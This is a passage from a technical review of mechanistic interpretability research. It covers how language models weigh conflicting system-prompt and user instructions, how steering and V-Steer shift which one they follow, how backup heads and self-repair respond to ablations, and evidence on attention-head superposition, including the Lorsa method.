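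The probes also did not clearly generalise across kinds of instruction. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of instruction and tested it on another, its balanced accuracy averaged 50 percent in Qwen, the same as guessing, and 56 percent in gpt-oss-20b. A shared signal meaning "the system prompt wins" should transfer much better. Even within a category, the averages were only 68 and 65 percent, so much of the high overall accuracy may come from differences between categories, although smaller training sets could also lower these figures.

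### Steering towards the system prompt

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added probe directions to Llama's residual stream after layer 12 while it generated answers. They used four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They counted only coherent answers, because broken text can pass automatic checks. With one setting, 27.6 percent of all answers passed as following the system prompt, but 98.3 percent of them were repetitive loops.

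The most effective steering direction was the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict. It raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 percent. At a lower strength, the average direction reached 39.5 percent, while the four probes used separately reached 11 to 26 percent. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition.

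So the model's activations contain directions that can change which instruction it follows, but it's less clear that the best-scoring direction represents obedience to the system prompt. At the highest-scoring steering strength, Llama wrote plain text in 85 percent of cases when the system prompt asked for it and the user asked for JSON. When the instructions were swapped, steering almost never made it write JSON. The tense conflict was similar, with 95 percent compliance under one arrangement of the instructions and almost none when they were swapped. In these two conflicts, the direction may have favoured a kind of output regardless of who asked for it. One steered answer avoided the past tense by using the future tense, and the automatic check counted this as following an instruction to use the present.

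The other two conflicts are better evidence of a signal about the source, because steering raised compliance above 65 percent whichever instruction was in the system prompt. But the researchers built the average direction from the same four conflicts they tested it on. The average may work because the four probes share something general, or because it contains a useful part of each. Testing it on other conflicts would help distinguish these explanations.

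In an earlier experiment, steering did not have its intended effect. Llama-3.1-8B tends to follow instructions that have majority support. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) took the model's average activation on prompts with such an instruction and subtracted its average on prompts where the system and user disagreed. Zeng then added this difference to the model's activations to try to make it obey the system prompt. On a question about China's capital, adding more of the difference made answers shorter both when the system asked for brevity and when the user did. A random vector also shortened the answers in one of these two arrangements.

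### What a head contributes from each instruction

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, worked with attention heads rather than a direction in the residual stream. Suppose the system prompt says to answer in English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin with "Je". Through a given head, the token at position $j$ contributes

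$$c_j = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u$$

to the logit of "Je", where $i$ is the last position in the prompt, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value and $u$ is the unembedding vector for "Je". This is direct logit attribution, split up by the token that the head reads. Adding up $c_j$ over each instruction shows how much support "Je" gets directly from the system's words and from the user's.

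V-Steer selects heads through which the user's instruction supports the predicted token more than the system's instruction does. It then multiplies the stored values for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's by 0.25. If a head gives the two instructions weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the edit has the same effect on the head's output as changing those weights to 0.70 and 0.15. The actual attention weights stay the same at that step, so other tokens lose no weight, whereas raising a score before the softmax would reduce theirs. Because V-Steer makes the edit after the model has processed the prompt, it changes what generated tokens receive from the instructions but not how the instructions affected each other earlier.

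On one set of conflicts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. Editing a random half of the heads raised it to 58.6 percent, and editing all of them raised it to 83.9 percent. Editing only the heads V-Steer had not selected lowered it to 5.4 percent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method identifies the heads that drive the conflict. But the poor result for the unselected heads follows partly from how V-Steer selects heads. In the unselected heads, the system's instruction supports the model's current first word about as much as the user's does, or more, so amplifying the system's instruction there can reinforce the answer the experimenters want to change. The gain from editing a random half suggests that many heads carry the instructions' influence.

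With V-Steer, the experimenters decide which instruction should win by choosing which words to amplify. They also used it in reverse on prompts that attributed one instruction to a CEO and the other to an intern. Amplifying the intern's instruction and weakening the CEO's reduced Llama's compliance with the CEO from 42.1 to 14.9 percent. These results show that a model's choice depends on what heads copy from the two instructions, but they don't show that the heads compare the sources' authority. The researchers leave open whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for deciding priority.

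### Heads whose attention changes

Another way to look for the relevant heads is to compare attention with and without a conflict. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored every head in two models on three kinds of change. Size is the total absolute change in the attention weights, direction is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two attention patterns, and spread is a symmetric version of the KL divergence between them. For a head whose weights on two tokens change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the three measures are 0.40, 0.077 and 0.081. The researchers rescaled each measure across heads and took a weighted average of the three.

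The highest-scoring heads clustered in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Wan and colleagues conclude that such heads resolve instruction conflicts, but the score doesn't measure what a head copies. Suppose that, at full weight, attending to one token would add 1 to the lead of the system's preferred answer, and attending to the other would subtract 1. The change in attention then moves the head's contribution from +0.2 to −0.2. If both tokens would add the same amount, the head's contribution doesn't change, even though its score is the same as in the first case. A head can also affect the outcome without a change in attention if the values it copies change.

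The prompts with and without a conflict also contain different user messages, so some heads may be responding to the different words rather than to the conflict. Comparing two user messages that both agree with the system prompt would show how much attention varies when there is no conflict.

Wan and colleagues tested the selected layers by fine-tuning them. In one setup, where several copies of Llama worked together on medical questions, accuracy was 29.2 percent before fine-tuning, 34.8 percent after training the selected layers and 31.3 percent after training random layers. The selected layers may therefore be useful places to train, but the experiment doesn't show that their heads determine which instruction the model follows, because it didn't remove the heads or restore their original attention.

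Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, distinguish what attention heads attend to from their causal effect when a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B", makes a model abandon a correct answer. Heads they call "readers" usually attend most to the letter in the hint. "Writers" usually attend most to other tokens, but replacing their outputs with those from the prompt without the hint restores many correct answers. The researchers warn that a reader may attend to "B" because the model is already about to choose it.

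Restoring the outputs of the eight heads with the largest individual effects reversed 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers in three models. Restoring random heads reversed at most 8 percent. In another test, restoring three reader heads and three writer heads reversed about half of the changed answers, and restoring the writer heads alone reversed almost as many. The reader heads may still matter, because their effect could pass through the writer heads.

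Gupta and colleagues also tested attention directly. They took two versions of a model from successive training stages and, in six middle layers, replaced one version's attention patterns with those the other produced on the same prompts. In two model families, this moved the effect of the hint 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level. Swapping attention patterns in random sets of layers that excluded the main readers and writers moved it by less than 30 percent. Changes in attention can therefore change behaviour, though this test covered whole layers rather than single heads.

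### How near this comes to arbitration

The three models that favour the system prompt come closest to arbitration, since they seem to have a rule about whom to follow. In Gemma-4-31B, an instruction's win rate was 45 points higher when it came from the system prompt than when it came from the user's message, averaged over many kinds of instruction. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering only in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives system instructions less weight, so they haven't shown what produces the apparent rule in the other three models.

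The probes also don't isolate a representation of disagreement, because every case they classified contained a conflict and they predicted only which instruction would prevail. Zeng's measure of conflict detection has a similar limit. In 25.6 percent of prompts where the system and user instructions disagreed, one instruction raised the logit of the predicted word and the other lowered it, which is consistent with the model simply adding the two effects.

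### Heads or the residual stream

The evidence doesn't show which heads produce the signal. Zeng found that probes predicted which instruction would win about equally well from attention layer outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. An attention layer's output combines the outputs of all its heads, and those heads may only be copying a signal from earlier components. Steering the residual stream doesn't locate the source either, because every later head and MLP can read the added vector.

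A method for ordinary tasks shows how researchers could connect attention heads to steering. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) selected 20 heads by how much their typical outputs on a task helped a model that had no useful instructions. Adding the sum of those outputs to the residual stream raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. The important heads depended on how the prompt specified the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the top 20 heads for written instructions were also in the top 20 for worked examples.

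The study didn't include conflicting instructions, but the same method could test whether a few heads supply the signal that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found. Researchers could record heads' outputs when the model follows the system prompt and insert them into trials where it would otherwise follow the user. If this made the model follow the system prompt in new kinds of conflict, whatever the system prompt's instruction was, those heads would be supplying a general signal about the instruction's source. If it worked only for particular formats, the heads would more likely be supplying the format itself.

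## Ablation studies of how heads respond to one another

Three name mover heads do most of the copying when GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

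A later head can change its contribution simply because its input has changed. Recent experiments make this a more likely explanation for the behavior of the eight heads than a mechanism that detects a failure and compensates for it. If heads had such a mechanism, they might also be able to settle a conflict by adjusting to one another.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found these heads when they first mapped the circuit and named them backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that McGrath and colleagues (2023) then found a similar effect when they deleted whole layers on prompts about facts. McGrath's group called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Most researchers now use the broader term self-repair for recovery from damage inside the model. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*,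 treat recovery from a damaged prompt as a separate problem.

To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda compare two changes in the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the model's actual output. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. If nothing else in the model changes, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes in the rest of the model have offset the other 0.3.

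Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the loss of a head, on ordinary text rather than on one narrow task. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens, replacing one head's output at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. In this model and others, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, and the prediction improved without the head. For some heads, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the output would change.

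### What makes up for a missing head

Part of the repair requires no response from any head or neuron. If an ablation shortens the residual stream's vector, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and so enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and no other component responding, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

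Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 10, and ablating the head lowers the divisor by about 2 percent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so the change in the divisor makes up almost 40 percent of the loss.

Removing a component tends to lower the divisor, because components often write in similar directions and the total becomes shorter without one of them. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor fell on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across many layers, normalisation made up around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, although they regard this figure as only a rough indication.

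A second mechanism is that deleting a component also stops later components from suppressing its output. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* and trace much of it to a few MLP neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens with the most self-repair.

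Attention heads can also respond to an ablation by suppressing less. McDougall and colleagues deleted the name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured the change in each later head's contribution to the correct name's lead. The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 39 percent of the total change. Both normally suppress the name that the name movers predict, so they had less to suppress once the name movers were deleted.

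Backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" when the name movers predict it, and so copy the name less. This happens because the name movers' output changes the backup heads' queries. Deleting the name movers removes this effect, and the backup heads copy more. McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction in that output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", which made little difference to most backup heads. These heads must therefore respond mainly to something else in the output, which the researchers did not identify.

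Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model might have backup heads because several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest one would do it and write a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal would be missing too, and a later head would do the job. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads copied names. Backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. But Rushing and Nanda call the idea speculative, and note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

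### Finding backup heads by testing them twice

A backup head is easy to miss because deleting it from an intact model does little. Gong and colleagues therefore test each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once after deleting them. They score the head by how much its importance grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{name movers deleted}) - \mathcal{E}(u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far deleting head $u$ shifts the model's output. If deleting a head shifts the output by 0.05 at first and by 0.40 once the name movers are gone, its score is 0.35. A head that shifts the output by 0.90 both times gets a score of 0, however important it is.

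They checked the resulting ranking against the eight documented backup heads using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Deleting each head once from the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60, and testing each head twice raised it to 0.94. Since the 133 other heads greatly outnumber the backup heads, even the ranking from testing twice has some non-backup heads near the top.

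The backup heads respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to severe damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the name movers, and kept the 16 whose deletion did the most similar amount of damage. Deleting these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than a random ranking. Normalisation doesn't explain the response either. When the researchers held its divisors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance and the AUC rose to 0.98.

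In the most direct test, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers and blocked the response of the eight documented backup heads by holding them at their outputs from the intact model. The lead of "Mary" fell by 0.57 logits more than it did without the blocking, so the response does preserve the answer. Blocking it prevented a rise of 1.11 in the backup heads' direct contributions, about twice the resulting loss, so other components presumably made up some of the difference.

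The method is less reliable outside this circuit. In twelve further tests covering four mechanisms, Gong and colleagues compared its scores with the repair they measured by holding heads fixed. The two rankings agreed in eleven tests, but only slightly, with an average agreement of 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

### Treating ablation as a dose

Deleting a component lets researchers compare only two states of the model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead changed a component's signal by degrees. They argue that what looks like a response to damage is a relationship that already exists in the undamaged model.

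They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claim. One might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and its partner place it in Rome. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the lead of the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them, they set the activation to

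$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a').$$

The number $\lambda$ controls the neuron's activation. At +1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 its activation doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the activation it would normally have for the opposite verdict.

A standard ablation also gives a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. If the activations are 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, twice as far past neutral as a full reversal. If they are 6 and 5, the same ablation gives a dose of −11. Setting the neuron to its average gives a dose closer to neutral, but this dose also varies between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to two of GPT-2's name movers and found that replacing a head with its average put 40 percent of the prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to +1 for L9H6, and 8 percent for L9H9. Some of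 the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda observed may come from these differences in dose.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contribution of a later unit $r$ changed with the dose. They define this contribution, $E_r$, as how much the lead of the correct verdict falls when they replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement. A positive number means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative number means that it opposes it. Between the doses −1 and +1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

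$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The first term is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because its support for the verdict falls as the core's rises, and a unit with a positive slope is a *relay*.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has $\text{own} = -0.393$ and $\gamma = -0.398$. In the intact model, it contributes $-0.393 - 0.398 = -0.791$, which opposes the correct verdict. Its contribution is $-0.393$ when the core is neutral and almost zero when the core is reversed ($-0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005$). Someone who saw only the intact and reversed states would conclude that the neuron had compensated for 0.8 logits of the loss.

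#### How well the line fits

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The straight-line fits are approximate. They predicted the results at doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which the researchers had left out when fitting them, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A slightly curved line did better, as did joining neighbouring measurements. Beyond a full reversal, the contributions level off and the line no longer applies. The balance between counterweights and relays also may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues chose units that directly raise or lower words such as "true" and "false".

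Of these 68 units, 49 are MLP neurons, one is a combination of neurons and 18 are single directions within a head's output. None is a whole head, so the results from the four larger models provide little evidence about how heads respond to one another.

Better evidence about heads comes from GPT-2 Small. The researchers used L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and swapped the two names between prompts. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: L10H7, five backup name movers and the name mover L10H0. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest, which fits its role in copy suppression. Two of the other three heads showed almost no response.

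The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to the core mostly through L10H7, so they controlled L10H7 along with the core. The response became nearly straight, and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. A head's measured response can therefore depend on which other heads the experimenter leaves free to change. McDougall and colleagues had already found that deleting L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more, because L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 has suppressed a prediction.

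The count of seven depends somewhat on the method. With different reference activations, all ten heads had a reliable slope. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the heads no longer had one, but a head in layer 8 did, even though it can't receive anything from the core.

#### Signs of the response in the weights

If the response exists before any damage, the model's weights should contain some trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions each later unit reads. Units better aligned with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four larger models. The comparison predicts the relative size of a slope but not its sign.

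For the ten GPT-2 heads, the correlation was 0.82 for the query weights, with no clear relationship for keys or values. This suggests that the name movers mainly change where later heads attend, as McDougall and colleagues had also found. The correlation is only suggestive, though, because it is based on ten heads.

### Recruited after damage or already present

One interpretation of these results is that backup components are inactive until a failure recruits them. The abstract of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, says that an ablation can activate a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues instead hold that the later components already respond to the core in the intact model, and that deleting the core only removes the input that was suppressing their contributions.

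Intermediate doses can distinguish these readings, but a full deletion can't. If damage recruits a component, its contribution should stay constant until the signal becomes weak enough and then change abruptly. If the response is always present, the contribution should change a little with every change in the dose. The table compares the Mistral neuron's line with the contributions of an imaginary neuron that matches it at both ends of the dose range but switches when the dose falls below zero.

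| Dose of the core's signal | Response always present | Response switches on |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.791 | −0.791 |
| +0.5 | −0.592 | −0.791 |
| 0 | −0.393 | −0.791 |
| −0.5 | −0.194 | 0.005 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The measurements clearly favour a gradual response. At the two half doses, the Mistral neuron's actual contributions differed from the line by at most 2.1 percent of the range of its values. For the ten GPT-2 heads, only two of the forty measurements at half doses missed the lines by more than two standard errors, both for L10H7. The experiment tested only five doses between −1 and +1, so it can't rule out every kind of curve, but an abrupt switch would have been easy to see.

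Gong and colleagues' own results also fit a gradual response. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, so as a group they were not dormant. Their contribution grew steadily as the researchers deleted more name movers.

Even a head that contributes nothing in the intact model could follow such a line. If $\text{own} = 0.4$ and $\gamma = -0.4$, the head contributes 0 at a dose of +1, 0.4 at 0 and 0.8 at −1. It seems to become active as the dose falls, but it follows the same rule throughout. This example also shows that a counterweight does not have to oppose the correct answer. L10H0 normally copies the correct name, and it counts as a counterweight because it adds less when the other name movers are active.

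Gong and colleagues also report that deleting the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Either recruitment or a constant relationship could produce this result. As an example of a constant relationship, suppose that the name movers contribute 2.0 and the backup heads 0.5, and that the backup heads would contribute 1.5 without the name movers. Deleting the name movers reduces the total by 1.0, and deleting the backup heads reduces it by 0.5. Deleting both removes the whole 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 that the separate losses add up to.

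Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that this one relationship explains self-repair in general. That is harder to accept, because they tested one kind of question in the larger models and one task in GPT-2, while Rushing and Nanda worked with ordinary text. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but Rushing and Nanda found a larger share. This may be partly because swapping one activation for another needn't shorten the residual stream vector as deleting a head does. If so, the larger share is a real effect of deletion that the dose law doesn't cover.

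### Whether a head's role carries over to other prompts

Calling a head a backup head or a context head implies that it does the same job in other prompts. Researchers usually base these labels on what happens when they remove the head, what a probe can decode from it, and whether restoring its output repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether a head that passes all three tests also passes a fourth, in which the experimenter moves its output into a prompt that requires a different computation.

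The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers, and adding or subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B made the correct answer about 6.5 times less probable on the clock problems, but no more than 1.6 times less probable on any other kind of task. A probe on such selected heads in Qwen identified the kind of task with 77 to 91 percent accuracy. After ablating L0H0, the most important of the five, Quirke found that restoring its output only at the prompt tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage, while restoring it only at the answer repaired 6 percent.

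This head carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add, although by the usual standards it looks like part of the mechanism that selects the model's operation. When Quirke inserted its output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem, the answer to the addition problem became 3.4 times as probable. Inserting an output from another problem that required the same operation had a larger effect, a factor of 3.8.

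That is less surprising given that L0H0 is in the first layer, so it reads only the tokens' starting vectors, before any other component has processed them. Without the control, the head would have seemed to have a much more specific role.

Quirke ran the full set of controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them. The same method worked when the receiving prompt left the task open, but replacing an operation that the prompt already specifies is harder. In small transformers that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction, the method replaced the operation in only one of three training runs. Some heads may therefore carry a reusable instruction that the method can't transfer.

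None of Quirke's tasks involved a conflict, but the fourth test applies directly to claims that a head resolves one. Suppose that deleting a head makes a model say that Messi plays basketball, and restoring it brings back "football". This shows that the head matters in that prompt. If the head controls whether the model relies on the prompt, copying its output into a prompt with a false claim about a capital city should also change whether the model accepts that claim. Output copied from a prompt without a contradiction should not have this effect. If it does, the head is more likely to be carrying something else, such as the topic or a particular answer.

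### Which kind of independence fails

These results show that removing one head can change the effects of others. A change in the normalisation divisor could cause this without any information passing between heads. But the backup heads kept most of their response when Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, and McDougall and colleagues traced the response to the later heads' queries. So some information does pass between these heads. The results don't cover heads in the same layer, and they don't test whether heads' outputs overlap statistically.

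This dependence falls short of negotiation, which would require each head to adjust to the other, because L10H7 can't affect L9H9 in return at that token. L10H7 also suppresses predictions that nothing contradicts, so its response isn't evidence that it has detected a disagreement.

The dose method could test whether a later head does something closer to arbitration. An experimenter could vary the strength of the "basketball" signal in two prompts, one about Messi and one about an invented athlete for whom the model has learned no sport. If the head only suppresses copied words, the slope of its response to the signal should be about the same in both prompts. If the slope changes whenever the prompt contradicts a learned fact, across different topics and wordings, the head's response would depend on the disagreement itself. None of these studies made that comparison.

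## Whether a single head is the right unit

Most of the experiments so far change a whole head at a time. If removing L10H7 raises the logit of "Mary", then the head as a whole lowers it. Saying that one head opposes another requires two further assumptions, that each head has one function and that each function belongs to one head, and neither follows from the equations.

Heads in the same layer compute separately, but the training loss depends only on their combined output. Suppose two of them attend to the same positions with the same weights $a_{ij}$, and have the OV circuits $M_1$ and $M_2$. Together they add

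$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j M_1 + \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j M_2 = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\,(M_1 + M_2).$$

The two heads affect the model's predictions only through the sum $M_1 + M_2$. If the layer has to add 3 to the logit of "basketball", one head can add all of it, each head can add 1.5, or one can add 5 while the other subtracts 2.

### Pruning

The first evidence that heads overlap came from removing them. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found they could remove a large share of a trained model's heads with little loss of performance, and that some layers worked with a single head. In translation models, the layers that connect the output to the source sentence depended more on having many heads.

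Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a gate to each head and trained the gates with a penalty for leaving them open. In an English–Russian translation model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence. The BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match human ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15. Heads with a recognisable linguistic role were removed last.

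One explanation is that models have more heads than they need. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) tested this in a toy model whose task depended on a known number of hidden features. The researchers could remove almost all the heads beyond one per feature, so a model with ten heads could lose about six on a task with four features. This result applies to two variants of softmax that let a head reduce its weights when it has nothing relevant to attend to. Under ordinary softmax, such a head still attends to irrelevant tokens and adds noise.

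A head can also seem unnecessary because it supplies a small part of something that many heads do together. *HydraHead* hints at this. It measures how much each of Qwen3-1.7B's 448 heads contributes to finding an item hidden in a long text. Only 29 heads had an effect of at least 1 percent of the maximum, while 407 had less than 0.5 percent. Disabling just the top few heads ruined the model's accuracy.

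The authors then converted most heads to a more efficient form of attention and retrained the model. When 25 percent of the heads kept ordinary attention, accuracy on texts with several hidden items was 38.4 percent. When only 10 percent kept it, accuracy fell to 18.7 percent, even though that left about 45 ordinary heads and only 29 had seemed important. They suggest that their importance scores may be incomplete or that their training method can't preserve the ability. Small contributions from many of the other heads would also explain the drop.

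### Similar and unrelated outputs

Some pairs of heads in Qwen3-1.7B have outputs that point in similar directions, as copies would, but most layers also contain the nearly orthogonal pairs mentioned earlier. *HydraHead* converts each head's output into logits separately and finds that the 16 heads of a middle or late layer favour many different tokens. It concludes that the heads aren't redundant copies.

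Two heads can share a function even when their outputs are nearly orthogonal. Suppose one head writes $(10, 0, 1)$ and another writes $(0, 10, 1)$. If the third direction supports "basketball", each head supplies half of that signal. Comparing their whole outputs would miss this shared role, because their cosine similarity is about 0.01.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, looked at all the heads in a layer together. In a standard model, the heads' subspaces would exactly fill the residual stream if none of them overlapped. The researchers measured how evenly the outputs spread over the available dimensions. With $p_k$ for the share of the total spread along the $k$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, the effective rank is

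$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give about 1.75. The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60 percent of the number of dimensions in the residual stream, compared with around 90 percent for MLP outputs. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the effective rank is low because the heads' subspaces overlap. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the effective rank would also be low if each head wrote mainly along a few of its own directions, without any overlap.

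### One function over several heads

Heads can share a function in such a way that none of them shows it alone. Suppose a layer has to read a number from the position of "basketball" and add it to that word's logit. The number there is 4, but the same direction of the residual stream also contains unrelated numbers at two other positions, 2 at "Messi" and 1 at "plays". Three heads divide the work as follows:

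| Head | Weight on "Messi" | Weight on "plays" | Weight on "basketball" | Sign of output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | + | 3.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | − | −1.5 |

The total is 4, the same as the number at "basketball". If the number at "Messi" changes from 2 to 10, the contributions become 7, 2.5 and −5.5, and the total is still 4. Together, the heads behave like one head that attends only to "basketball". With the original numbers, direct logit attribution would show C opposing A and B, and ablating C would raise the logit by 1.5. But C only removes what A and B have picked up at the wrong positions, so the heads are not promoting competing answers.

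This is one form of head superposition. In the other, a single head has several functions. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", but He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, point out that they also copy words and complete acronyms. The two forms can occur together. He and colleagues also cite a constructed model in which two heads perform five functions.

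In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for head superposition in a trained 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for one layer at a time, made of 100,000 features. Each feature reads a signal at one position and writes it at another, using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. The combination A + B − C from the example would be one such feature. Negative weights occur in practice, since many of the features they found attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

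Jermyn and colleagues then restricted each feature to the attention pattern of a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to reach the same error, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Some of this difference is expected, because a feature that can combine patterns has more freedom to fit the data. They consider the result moderate evidence for head superposition and ask readers to treat all their findings as preliminary.

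Functions may also extend over several layers. When the same researchers analysed the values of heads in layers 4 and 10 together, they needed about half as many active features as when they analysed the layers separately. This complicates the idea that a later head responds to an earlier one, because both may be supplying parts of the same function.

One of their features attends to surprising tokens, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. A model could use such a feature to detect contradictions, but a token can be surprising without contradicting anything.

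### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow heads

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace an attention layer with a much larger number of simpler heads. They found some interpretable ones, including heads that appeared to perform induction, but couldn't solve the practical problems of training the replacement. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from He and colleagues, got further.

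A Lorsa head has an ordinary attention pattern, but it reads only one direction and writes only one direction. Leaving out constant offsets, head $h$ produces a single number at position $i$, and the layer adds up the heads with the $K$ largest numbers:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_V^h), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\, w_O^h.$$

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active at each token. The Lorsa heads receive the same input as the original layer and are trained to minimise the squared difference between their total output and the layer's. Because training compares only these totals, a Lorsa head doesn't have to match any particular original head.

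#### How well it reproduces the layer

When He and colleagues compared different starting points for training, Lorsa left about 11 percent of the variation in the original output unexplained. This rose to 12.4 percent when they fixed its attention patterns to those of the original heads. They take the increase as a sign that Lorsa learns patterns the original heads don't have. But the increase is small, so this comparison suggests less head superposition than the experiment in which Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head.

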